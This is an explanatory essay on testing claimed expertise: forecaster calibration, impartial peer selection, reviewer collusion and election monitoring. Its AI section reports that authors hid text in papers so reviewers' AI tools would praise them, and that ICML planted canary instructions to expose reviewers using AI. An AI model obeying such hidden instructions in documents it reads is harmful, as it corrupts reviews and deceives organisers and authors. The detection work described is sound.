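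Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score uses squared gaps here. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. Suppose the river passes the mark every other day, and three entrants forecast it:

| Forecasts on alternate days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
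| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The Brier score ranks the third entrant, which is badly calibrated but has noticed the pattern, well ahead of the second, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. An ignorant entrant can't force its refinement score down by randomizing, because lowering that score requires sorting the days into groups that really differ.

The Brier score doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it has no natural passing score. If each day were an independent coin toss, even a perfect expert would score about 0.25. If the river rose above the mark on 1% of days, an entrant could forecast a 1% chance every day and score about 0.01. The council therefore has to compare entrants on the same days, and it can't tell from a score alone whether an entrant knew anything.

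It also has to keep the forecasts secret until everyone has submitted. Foster and Hart prove that anyone who sees an uncalibrated forecaster's forecasts before submitting their own can beat that forecaster in the long run. Each time the original forecaster announces 75%, the copier announces how often the event followed earlier forecasts of 75%. In the example above, a copier that repeats the third entrant's forecast the first time it sees each number, and corrects it afterwards, would have a Brier score of 0.00125 after 100 days, compared with 0.0625 for the entrant it copied. Copying from many forecasters isn't much harder. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed list of possible forecasts, the copier's total handicap grows only with the logarithms of the number of forecasters and the number of days.

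### What rivals add

The council has four entrants but so far has mostly tested them one at a time. It could ask them to judge one another, which has its own problems, or it could find where they disagree and check their claims against the river.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends calibration with a cross-calibration test, which groups days by what all the forecasters said. Suppose the institute says 40% and the company's panel says 30% on the same days. The event can't happen on both 40% and 30% of those days, so if they keep disagreeing, at least one of them will fail the test. To tell 40% from 30% with about 95% confidence, the council would need roughly 260 such days.

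A true expert passes this test with certainty in the long run, whatever the others do. If a true expert takes part, a false one fails for all but a small set of possible truths. "Small" here has a topological meaning, so the council can't turn it into a probability. A false expert can survive only for a finite time, but that time may have no fixed limit.

The test is weaker when no true expert takes part, because a false expert who knows the others' strategies can pass. Feinberg and Stewart show that a stricter version stops two false experts from passing together, again except in a small set of cases, but it also fails some true experts. That result depends on the false experts randomizing independently. If they coordinate, they can behave as one forecaster and all pass.

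Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a more direct comparison. The council multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and picks the forecaster with the larger product. If one of two forecasters knows the truth, either the test will probably pick that forecaster or the other's forecasts will be close to the truth on all but a limited number of days. That limit is the same for every strategy the ignorant forecaster might use, which makes this test more practical than cross-calibration.

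The comparison produces a winner even if neither forecaster knows the truth. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine a fair coin and two forecasters, one who always gives heads a 60% chance and one who always gives it 10%. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the product of the probabilities the first forecaster gave to the actual outcomes is about 2 × 10²¹ times the second's. The test correctly ranks the first forecaster higher, but the size of the ratio shows only that the second was worse.

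Collusion can defeat this comparison even when a true expert takes part. A ten-day contest has 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes. If the company could enter 1,024 panels under different names, each certain of a different sequence, one would have a perfect record and beat any honest expert who had expressed doubt. Covering every sequence over twenty days would take about a million panels, so a longer contest makes this strategy impractical. Limiting who can enter would also help.

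Some disagreements between forecasters never produce enough evidence to show who is better informed. Kavaler and Smorodinsky call a comparison ideal if it always identifies the better-informed forecaster with certainty in the long run. They prove that this is possible only when any two of the forecasters are mutually singular, meaning that each is certain the long-run data will follow a pattern the other considers impossible. Constant forecasts of 30% and 40% meet this condition, but the forecasts of two people who disagree about one winter and agree ever after do not.

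Their own test gives each forecaster a share of confidence in proportion to the forecaster's product. Suppose the institute gives this winter's flood a 20% chance, the company's panel gives it 10%, and they agree about everything else. The institute's share rises to two-thirds if the flood comes and falls only to 47% if it doesn't. An earlier version of the test, in Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), *On comparison of expert*, could end without a verdict, but a council that has to appoint someone can't always wait for a clear winner.

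### When forecasts decide a prize or a policy

A forecaster who wants the best expected Brier score does best by reporting honest probabilities. But an entrant in a contest wants to finish first, which can call for a different forecast. Suppose ten entrants forecast one event that they all know has a 60% chance of happening, and the best score wins, with ties broken at random. If everyone says 60%, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one entrant says 70% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, so its chance of winning rises to 60%, even though its expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.25.

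*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaces the rule that the best score wins with a separate lottery for each event. A better score gives an entrant a better chance of winning a point, and the entrant with the most points wins. With ten entrants, an entrant's chance of the point is one-tenth, plus one-tenth of the difference between its score and the average of the others' (higher scores are better). Exaggerating a forecast from 60% to 70% would then lower the chance from 10% to 9.9%. The lottery encourages honesty but makes the result depend more on luck, so the council needs many events before the best forecaster is likely to win.

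A market that chooses between policies has another weakness, because the city will see the result of only the policy it adopts. Suppose the market gives a 75% chance of a dry decade if the city builds wall A and a 50% chance if it builds wall B. A trader knows the true chances are 80% and 60%. The city will build the wall with the higher forecast and pay the trader for improving that wall's forecast, as measured by the Brier score.

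If the trader tells the truth, the city builds A and the trader earns an expected 0.0025, the square of the 5-point correction. If the trader instead lowers the forecast for A to 55% and raises B to 60%, the city builds B, the worse wall. The trader earns 0.01 for correcting B and loses nothing by lying about A, because nobody finds out how A would have performed.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, show that randomization can remove this incentive. The city gives every option some chance of being built, and divides the trader's payment by the chance it gave the option it builds. If it builds the favourite 99% of the time and the other wall 1%, it multiplies payments for the other wall by 100. The trader's expected payment is then the sum of the improvements for both walls, whatever the city's odds, so lying about A would cost the trader more than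 it gained. But the city would have to build the wall it thought worse one time in a hundred, and traders would need enough money to cover the occasional very large loss. The rule also assumes that traders care only about their market winnings, so it doesn't restrain a company whose land becomes more valuable if the city builds B.

### Moving a market from outside

Many researchers expected other traders to defeat such a company, because if it pushed a price too high, those traders could profit by pushing it back down. In an experiment by Colin Camerer at racetracks in the 1990s, the effect of large temporary bets seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

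Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on a much larger scale, using 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where users could give their winnings to charity. They randomly assigned each market to receive a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up experiment with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

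Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading, or a duplicate on another platform that gave traders a second estimate. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the effects of their bets may have lasted because the bets were small enough to leave the price plausible, so the effect of a much larger bet might not last as long. But each market in the experiment received only one such bet, and a company with a large stake could keep buying.

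Manifold's pricing rule also shows how little a small push can cost. An automated dealer holds "yes" and "no" shares and sets prices so that the product of the two holdings stays constant. Suppose it holds a million of each, so the price is 50%, and this is also the true probability. Raising the price to 55% takes about 105,500 and buys about 201,000 "yes" shares, each of which pays 1 if the event happens. Those shares are worth about 100,500 on average, so the manipulator expects to lose only about 5,000 if nobody trades against it. Repeated pushes against active traders would cost more, but the million the company would pay to raise its chances by two points would cover many of them.

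A 5-point change would be enough to reverse the city's decision whenever the forecasts for two walls were less than 5 points apart. A market about one city's flood defences would probably have few traders and no other market on the same question, which would make it one of the easier kinds of market to move.

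## What happens when the entrants judge one another?

The people best able to judge a deliberative process often run a competing one. The hydrologists on the university institute's panel would notice a careless flood forecast, and an experienced organiser of assemblies would notice if all of a rival's witnesses came from one side. Cross-calibration can test entrants against one another when their forecasts can be checked against what the river does, but it can't show whether an entrant listened to the right people. The council could therefore ask the four entrants to nominate one another and appoint the one with the most nominations.

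This gives each entrant a reason to lie. Suppose the market has nominated the assembly, the forum has nominated the panel, and the panel has nominated the market. The assembly thinks the panel is best, but if it nominates the panel, the panel wins with two nominations. If it nominates the forum instead, all four entrants tie and the assembly might win.

### Impartial rules

In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, Holzman and Moulin (2013) call a rule impartial if a person's vote can't affect whether that person wins. They assume that each person wants to win, doesn't care who wins if they don't, and has an honest opinion about the others. Under an impartial rule, such people have no reason to hide that opinion.

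It is hard for an impartial rule to choose well. Suppose two entrants nominate each other and the rule picks the first. The second must still lose if it withdraws its nomination, even though it is then the only entrant with any support. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proves that every impartial rule that picks a fixed number of winners without using chance can fail this way, unless everyone wins. Even a rule that eliminates just one entrant will sometimes eliminate the only one with a nomination. According to *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023), a rule that may leave some places unfilled can do better, but that doesn't help a council with a single mandate.

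Abstentions make these failures easy to construct, but banning abstentions isn't enough to prevent them. Holzman and Moulin prove that if everyone must nominate exactly one other person, no impartial rule without chance can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that anyone whom all the others nominate wins. Their own rules divide the group into districts and look for a majority favourite in each. If no district has one, a default winner takes the prize, possibly without a single nomination.

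### Separating jurors from candidates

Rules that use chance do better. The simplest, which Alon and colleagues proposed, randomly divides the entrants into jurors and candidates. For a single prize, the council can toss a coin to assign each entrant to a group. It then counts only the jurors' nominations and appoints the candidate with the most, breaking ties at random. If all four become jurors, it draws a winner by lot. An entrant's vote therefore counts only when that entrant can't win.

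Suppose the assembly, the market and the forum all nominate the panel, and the panel nominates the market. The coins can fall in 16 equally likely ways:

- In seven, the panel is a candidate and there is at least one juror. Every possible juror nominates the panel, so it wins.
- In four, the panel is a juror and the market is a candidate. The market wins on the panel's nomination.
- In three, the panel and the market are both jurors, and the assembly or the forum wins without any nominations.
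- In the other two, all four are candidates or all four are jurors, and the council draws lots.

The panel wins about 47% of the time. The winner has 1.69 nominations on average, or 56% of the panel's three.

The rule guarantees at least 25% on any set of nominations, because the most-nominated entrant is a candidate half the time and, on average, half of its supporters are jurors. The worst case is a single nomination, which counts only if the coins make the nominator a juror and the nominee a candidate. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) shows that the guarantee rises to 37.5% if the most-nominated entrant has two or three nominations.

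They also prove that a better rule, their permutation mechanism, can guarantee 50%. It examines the entrants one at a time in random order and keeps a provisional leader. A newcomer takes the lead if it has at least as many nominations from eliminated entrants as the leader had when it took the lead. An entrant's own vote counts only after it has been eliminated, so the vote can't help it. Under this rule, the panel in the example above wins unless it comes first in the order, which happens a quarter of the time. Across all orders, the winner has 2.5 nominations on average.

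No impartial rule can guarantee more than 50%. If two entrants nominate each other, one of them has at most an even chance of winning. If that entrant withdraws its nomination of the other, it has the only remaining nomination, but its chance stays the same because the rule is impartial.

The limit is less severe in other cases. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) proves that the permutation mechanism's guarantee approaches 75% as the leading entrant's nominations increase. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) shows that the guarantee is two-thirds if everyone has to nominate exactly one other entrant. Alon and colleagues find that the loss almost disappears when there are many winners, so a council with one mandate to award is in the hardest position. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) lets the rule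 use a prediction of which entrants will lead. With many winners, this rule comes close to the maximum if the prediction is right and still guarantees about 63% if it is wrong.

### Two entrants with a deal

An impartial rule prevents entrants from helping themselves, but not from helping each other. Suppose the market and the forum agree to nominate each other instead of the panel, and the council uses the coin-toss rule:

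| Entrant | Chance of winning with honest nominations | Chance after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 46.9% | 25% |
| Market | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| Forum | 12.5% | 25% |
| Assembly | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Both partners gain. Neither can increase its own chance of winning with its vote, but each can increase the other's.

Alon and colleagues prove that a rule can't prevent such deals and still choose much better than a random draw. With four entrants and no nominations, at least two entrants have at most a one-third chance of winning. If these two nominate each other, a collusion-proof rule can't increase both their chances, so one of them still has at most a one-third chance. If that entrant withdraws its nomination, its chance stays the same, but it is now the only entrant with a nomination. The rule therefore can't guarantee more than a third of the maximum, while a random draw guarantees a quarter.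 With 100 entrants, the figures are 1/99 and 1/100.

The landowning company could exploit this by sponsoring two entrants. Holzman and Moulin's assumption that losers don't care who wins also fails here, because the company would gain from any winner willing to build on the flood plain.

### Authors who review their rivals

Computer science conferences often have competitors judge one another, because many of the people qualified to review a paper have submitted their own. Reviewers score the papers, and the organisers accept roughly those with the highest scores. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) points out that authors whose papers would otherwise be rejected therefore have a reason to mark down the papers ranked above theirs. Organisers could avoid this by dividing the authors into groups, having each group review another group's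 papers, and deciding in advance how many papers to accept from each group.

Fischer and Klimm describe a US National Science Foundation grant programme in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals. Applicants' own chances depended partly on how closely their reviews agreed with other people's, so the process was deliberately not impartial. This rewarded reviewers for taking care, but could also have rewarded them for guessing what others would say.

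Much of the documented manipulation has involved favours between authors and reviewers. Large conferences use software to assign papers to reviewers, based on how closely a paper's text matches a reviewer's past work and on bids, in which reviewers mark the papers they would like to review. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a report of an investigation at an Association for Computing Machinery conference. The investigation found that committee members and authors had "colluded to bid and push for each other's papers".

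Jecmen and colleagues tested how much bidding could influence which papers a reviewer is assigned by adding simulated bids to data from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. One reviewer bid for a single target paper and against every other. The reviewer whose text matched the paper eighth best was never assigned it without bidding, but always was with this strategy. The hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

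Some conferences responded by abolishing bids and relying on text matching. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024) shows that colluders can manipulate text matching too, although many researchers considered it robust. A reviewer can choose which past papers the software uses, and an author can adjust a submission's wording to resemble a particular reviewer's work.

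### Collusion between strangers

Reviewers no longer need to know each other to collude. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) reports cases of reviewers recruiting strangers on public social platforms, each offering to bid on the other's paper and give it a high score.

In their model, such a deal should fail if it happens only once. By the time a reviewer writes the favourable review, it can't affect the partner's review of the reviewer's own paper. Keeping the promise takes effort and risks punishment, so both would break it. Expecting this, they wouldn't bid for each other's papers or reply to the advertisement.

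Repetition changes the incentives. Authors see their own reviews, major conferences have deadlines every few months, and group members can expose a partner who cheats. If δ is the value of the next round relative to this one, including the chance that the partnership survives, the deal can last when:

δ ≥ (expected penalty + effort)/b + (cost of bidding)/(ρb)

Here b is the value of receiving an inflated review, and ρ is the chance that a bid leads to the assignment. Suppose the expected penalty is 10% of b and bidding costs nothing. If writing a convincing false review takes effort worth 40% of b, δ has to be at least 0.5. If AI assistance cuts that effort to 8% of b, the minimum δ falls to 0.18. In Xing and Brian's simulated population, the same fall in effort increased the share of reviewers who could sustain a deal from 68% to 92%.

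Xing and Brian also simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, because conferences don't publish reviewers' bids. Without a bid, a reviewer had a 0.3% chance of getting a partner's paper. A bid raised this to 31%, and a bid combined with manipulated text matching raised it to 86%. A two-person deal raised a participant's chance of acceptance from 25% to 28.2%. The best detector scored only 0.32 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines the share of colluders it catches with the share of its accusations that are correct.

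Other work also finds that bids are weak evidence of collusion. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) found that, in one data set, undetected colluders could get assigned to up to 30% of their partners' papers. *CABAL* (2026), another simulation, suggests that honest and dishonest bids look alike because experts in the same small field naturally bid on one another's papers. In that simulation, biased reviews did more damage than the bids, but the bids gave colluders the chance to write those reviews.

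### Making the assignment partly random

Jecmen and colleagues propose limiting the probability that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. Their algorithm has two steps:

1. It finds the assignment probabilities that produce the best expected match between reviewers and papers without exceeding the limit.
2. It draws an actual assignment with those probabilities, while giving every paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers.

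If each paper needs three reviewers and no one may have more than a 50% chance of being assigned to it, at least six people must have a chance of reviewing it. On the 2018 ICLR data, this limit kept 90.8% of the best possible match score. A simulated cheat who could otherwise guarantee getting a paper got it at most half the time. The limit works the same way against a reviewer who wants to sink a rival's paper.

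The 9.2% loss is in the software's estimate of how well reviewers match papers, and the quality of the reviews may fall by more or less. The limit also applies to each pair separately, so a reviewer with ten partners could still expect to receive up to five of their papers. The algorithm does nothing about dishonest reviews once papers are assigned.

Xing and Brian add a second argument for randomizing. When a colluder doesn't get a partner's paper, the partner can't tell whether the colluder was unlucky or never bid. In their simulation without randomization, the most sophisticated colluders got the paper 67% of the time, so a colluder who always bid as agreed would miss twice in a row only about 11% of the time, and partners could treat a few misses as cheating. Randomization cut the success rate to 31%, so the same colluder would miss six times in a row about 11% of the time. By the time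 anyone could be reasonably sure of cheating, the cheat would have gained too much for the threat of ending the deal to deter them.

This second effect depends on how patient the colluders are and how often they will punish an honest partner by mistake. Xing and Brian set that limit at 10%. If colluders accepted 16%, they could end a deal after five misses, which would still deter cheating according to the model's figures. The direct effect is more secure, since randomization more than halved the success rate while keeping 96.8% of the match quality in honest assignments.

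### AI enters the review process

AI makes dishonest reviews easier to produce and lets honest but busy reviewers avoid reading the papers they review. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, judged that AI had written 15,899 of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference, or 21%, and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram has a commercial interest in such findings, but it also tested its software on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and found that it labelled none of them as fully AI-written.

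ICLR had allowed the use of AI on condition that authors and reviewers disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The organisers ran two detectors on all reviews and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. In its retrospective, ICLR explains that it didn't want to punish reviewers who had used AI to write up sound judgments. It was stricter with papers that cited nonexistent publications. At least three people checked each suspect paper, and the organisers rejected those confirmed to contain invented citations.

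The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested whether reviewers kept an explicit promise. For 2026, some reviewers agreed to use no AI. The organisers hid instructions in each paper telling any AI system that read it to include two phrases in its review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report the results:

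- The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had broken their promise, in 795 reviews, or about 1% of all the conference's reviews.
- They rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the reviewers whom those papers' authors had put forward were among the violators.
- They removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

People checked every case by hand, and Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001. But the test must have missed many violations, because word of it spread early in the review period and reviewers could easily avoid it. The 1% is therefore a minimum for one kind of rule-breaking. It doesn't contradict Pangram's 21%, which covers another conference with different rules.

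The results show that some reviewers broke an agreement, but not that their reviews were poor. Agarwal and colleagues say they make no judgment about the quality of the flagged reviews. *AI's latest casualty*, a forum post about the ICML figures, suggests that the 51 removed reviewers had let AI think for them.

Authors have also hidden text in their papers, hoping that a reviewer's AI would follow it and praise the work. ICML's 2025 organisers declared this to be misconduct and compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept one (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They allowed hidden text that only detects AI use. When the organisers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used such text, Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, objected that it wouldn't solve the larger problems of peer review. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’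 use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, she argues that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the visible point of failure.

Conferences have also made penalties heavier. At ICML, a reviewer who neglects the job can lose all their own submissions, and ICML may give the names of people who broke its ethics rules to other conferences and journals that ask. In Xing and Brian's terms, this raises the expected penalty for colluding, but it has little effect while detection remains as poor as in their simulation.

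Secrecy about who reviews what also matters. ICLR (2025) reported that in November 2025 someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles its reviews, and collected names for more than ten thousand papers. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment followed immediately. The organisers reset all scores to what they were before authors replied to their reviews, and gave every paper a new area chair. Acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, which the organisers took as a sign of success. That suggests the emergency didn't disrupt the final decisions, but it doesn't show that the reviewers' opinions were good.

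A conference short of reviewers might use AI to screen the papers that nobody has time to read. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) models what happens if authors can run the same screening tool and pay to fix whatever it flags, without improving the research. When some authors do this and others don't, the value of acceptance equals the cost of fixing a paper divided by the chance that the tool, rather than an expert, will judge it, with any publication fee added afterwards. If fixing costs 300, there is no fee, and experts read a quarter of the papers, acceptance is worth 400. A more accurate tool would not change that figure unless it also made flaws more expensive to hide. The council would face the same problem if it screened bids with an AI system that the entrants could also use.

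### Does peer review still carry information?

Reviewers often disagreed long before AI could write reviews. In 2014, NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about 26% of them. With an acceptance rate of about 22.5%, this means that each committee would have rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. Their decisions were still clearly better than chance, since committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and found disagreement on 23%.

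Agreement between committees doesn't prove quality, since the same trick could fool both. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared the papers' scores with their citation counts. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that were later published elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones. But citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and a correlation is harder to find among accepted papers because their scores vary less.

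The evidence on collusion also doesn't show that gaming has made peer review uninformative. In Xing and Brian's simulation, when 5% of reviewers colluded in the most effective way, they pushed out 70 honest papers from about 1,500 accepted ones. Average quality fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, because the replacements were almost as good. No comparable study has yet measured how well the reviews of 2025 and 2026 predict later quality. AI-written reviews could be less predictive even without collusion, particularly if many reviewers use the same few systems and so repeat the same mistakes.

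This offers the council only limited reassurance. A conference that accepts 1,500 papers can tolerate 70 bad swaps near the threshold, but the council has only one mandate to give, and a single swap could put the company's panel in charge for ten years. The council can probably use rivals' reviews to eliminate the weakest entrants, but it has much less reason to trust them to choose between the best two. Strangers would find it hard to enforce a secret deal because the contest happens only once. A company that sponsors two entrants wouldn't have that problem, so the council would need to find out who is behind each entrant before counting any nominations.

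## Which checks on elections have been gamed, and which have held?

A council that doesn't trust rivals to judge one another could bring in outsiders, as many governments do for elections. Elections provide the longest record of people trying to pass a test of fair procedure so they can win or keep power. Some tests rely on a judge's reputation, some on a formula, and some on physical evidence such as paper ballots.

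### Why cheats invite observers

International election observers are foreigners whom a government invites to watch an election and report on how well it was run. By 2006, they were attending more than 80% of the world's elections (Hyde 2011, *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*). Even committed autocrats such as Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia sought reputable observers.

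Hyde explains this with a signalling argument like Spence's about education. Foreign governments wanted to reward democracies with aid, trade and recognition, but couldn't easily tell which leaders were sincere. Leaders who meant to hold honest elections invited observers to prove it, and they risked little by doing so because they didn't plan to cheat. As the practice spread, foreign governments came to assume that a leader who refused observers was cheating, unless the country was already an established democracy.

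Leaders who planned to cheat then had a reason to invite observers too. Suppose aid and recognition are worth 100 to a leader, who will certainly lose them by refusing observers. If observers catch 60% of cheats, and a cheat who is caught loses a further 20 through protests and sanctions, a cheat who invites observers can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20 = 28, while one who refuses gets 0. Once cheats invite observers too, an invitation no longer distinguishes them from honest leaders, and foreign governments have to rely on the observers' verdict.

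The observers do have some effect. Hyde measured it in Armenia's 2003 presidential election, which had widespread ballot stuffing. The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) gave each team a list of polling stations to visit. Its staff wanted only to spread the teams across the country and had no data on how each station was likely to vote, so the selection was close to random. In the first round, President Robert Kocharian averaged 54.2% of the vote at stations that observers didn't visit and 48.3% at those they did.

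Kocharian's official total was 49.48%, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff. Observers visited about 42% of the stations, so if they caused the whole gap in his vote share between visited and unvisited stations, they lowered his national share by roughly 2.5 points and forced the runoff. Geography may explain part of the gap, since the teams covered 70% of stations in the capital but only 28% in one rural region. The gap was still 5.5 points after Hyde allowed for urban stations and for those near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed territory that Kocharian came from. In the runoff, his share was still about 4 points lower at stations that observers had visited only in the first round.

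Observers had a different effect in Indonesia's 2004 election, where few people expected fraud on election day. Hyde helped the Carter Center, an American observer group, assign its teams at random. The incumbent did better where observers went, which Hyde attributes to officials following the rules more closely. Observers can therefore change the result even when there is little fraud to deter.

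### Cheating where observers are not looking

A leader who expects observers on election day can cheat earlier. After the OSCE condemned Armenia's 2003 election, Kocharian's government relied on biased media coverage and pressed public employees to campaign for it. Its supporters won the 2007 parliamentary election, which observers judged acceptable.

The political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno looked for this pattern in 944 elections between 1990 and 2007. They found that high-quality monitoring tended to precede declines in the rule of law, public administration and media freedom, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*. They argue that governments switched to methods that observers were less likely to criticise, and that some of these methods do more lasting damage than stuffing ballot boxes. Manipulating the courts and the press to win an election, for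 example, leaves both weaker afterwards.

The finding is a correlation, and governments that admit serious observers may differ from others in ways that also lead to decline. But the mechanism is plausible and applies to the city. If the council's inspectors attended only the public trial, the landowning company would have more reason to influence the choice of witnesses beforehand.

To keep up, many observer groups now station people around a country months before the vote and monitor how much airtime each candidate gets. Hyde describes an arms race in which each improvement in observation makes cheating more expensive and pushes it further from election day, where it is harder to prove. The evidence for this part of the argument comes from individual cases, since nobody can count the manipulation that observers miss.

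### Observers who always approve

A government can also look for more lenient observers. *Zombies Ahead* (Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) covers 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020 and identifies 141 monitoring groups. It defines a low-quality monitor as one that is neither willing nor able to report fraud. Low-quality monitors attended about 23% of the elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020, while the number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed roughly level.

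Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of 2020 shows how election observers can help a government. The OSCE concluded in a 42-page report that the law and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet countries, wrote ten pages and called the election competitive, open and free. Some groups' affiliations are even harder for the public to identify. Hyde describes a Russian organisation that took almost the same name as the CIS's own monitoring arm, denied any connection with it, and issued virtually identical reports.

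*Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey experiment in Turkey in which conflicting verdicts from observers raised people's opinion of an election and lowered their support for protest. A government facing a damning report can therefore gain from a second report by a friendly group, even if it only leaves people unsure whom to believe.

A country's level of democracy did not reliably predict whether it hosted low-quality monitors, although Sunn Bush and colleagues had expected autocracies to host more of them. Ties to Russia, the main sponsor of such groups, were a more consistent predictor. A country that exported nothing to Russia had a 42% chance of hosting one, compared with 60% for a country that sent a quarter of its exports there. These are also correlations, but they suggest that some governments invite friendly monitors to please a patron as well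 as to cover up fraud.

The study had to tell good monitors from bad ones, which is the council's problem applied to those who do the checking. One of its measures counts a group as low-quality if it hasn't signed an international declaration of principles for observers. The other does so if, for most elections, the group publishes either no final report or one of under three pages. These measures were useful to researchers looking back because the groups hadn't been trying to satisfy them. If donors began to rely on them, a friendly group could sign the declaration and write longer reports.

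Reputable observers aren't wholly consistent either. In an analysis of more than 600 elections in 138 countries, Western observers were less likely to allege significant fraud in sub-Saharan Africa than in elections of the same quality elsewhere (The Monkey Cage, *Do international observers go easy on African elections*, 2018).

Still, a bad report from election observers can cost a country foreign aid. After Zimbabwe's violent presidential election of 2002, the Organization for African Unity called the vote free and fair, although Mugabe's government had barred observers from six European countries. But the Commonwealth condemned the election and suspended Zimbabwe, and several donors cut off aid. Hyde cites an estimate that the country lost $4 billion in development aid over the following year.

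Election observers need an invitation because governments are sovereign. The council doesn't need entrants' permission to evaluate them, so it should choose and pay the evaluators itself. If entrants could choose their own, the company would soon find a respectable-sounding institute to certify its panel.

### Examiners with a stake in the result

Testing voters does not protect an election if the people who choose the examiner want the wrong result. From the 1890s, several states in the American South required people to prove that they could read or understand the constitution before registering to vote. Under Mississippi's 1890 constitution, applicants had to read any section of it, understand a section read aloud to them, or give a "reasonable interpretation" of it. A local registrar chose the section and decided what was reasonable.

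In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the US Supreme Court described how registrars often excused white applicants from literacy tests, gave them easy versions or helped them with the answers. Registrars typically gave Black applicants difficult versions, without help, and failed them for the slightest error. One white applicant in Louisiana passed the interpretation test by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH".

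Between 1954 and 1964, the share of Mississippi's voting-age Black residents who were registered to vote rose only from 4.4% to 6.4%. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the state's literacy tests, and by 1967 the share was about 60%. The Act also sent federal officials to register voters, so the end of the tests doesn't explain the whole rise.

Earlier sections dealt mostly with entrants who game a criterion, but here the examiners did it. The registrars served politicians elected by a mostly white electorate, and a fair test would have changed that electorate. An applicant couldn't overcome this by studying, because the registrar could always pick a harder passage. The registrars' verdicts therefore weren't a reliable sign of who could read. Even a fairly run test would have excluded Black applicants at a higher rate, since the same states had given them worse schools, and many people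 object on moral grounds to any competence test for voters.

A councillor friendly to the company could treat "sound reasoning" the same way, by putting hard questions to the university institute and easy ones to the company's panel. The council could prevent some of this by fixing the questions and the marking scheme in advance and hiding entrants' names from the markers. A formula would go further by removing the markers' discretion.

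### A formula for fair districts

American politicians have long drawn electoral districts to favour their own party, a practice called gerrymandering. Political scientists have proposed formulas to replace disputes over whether a map looks unfair. Several measure partisan symmetry, the idea that if two parties swapped their shares of the vote, they should also swap their shares of the seats.

The mean-median score is one of the simplest checks on a district map. It is a party's median vote share across districts minus its mean share. A score of zero counts as fair. A positive score suggests that the map favours the party, because the party does better in the middle district than overall and could win most of the seats with less than half the vote.

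Suppose party A has 70% of the vote in a state with four districts of equal size, and party B has the rest:

| | A's share in each district (%) | Mean | Median | Score | Seats for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 45, 78, 78, 79 | 70 | 78 | +8 | 3 |
| Map 2 | 69, 70, 70, 71 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 4 |

Under Map 1, B wins one seat out of four, close to its share of the vote, but the map's score suggests a gerrymander in A's favour. Under Map 2, B wins no seats and the map gets a perfect score. If A drew the districts, it could satisfy the formula while winning every seat.

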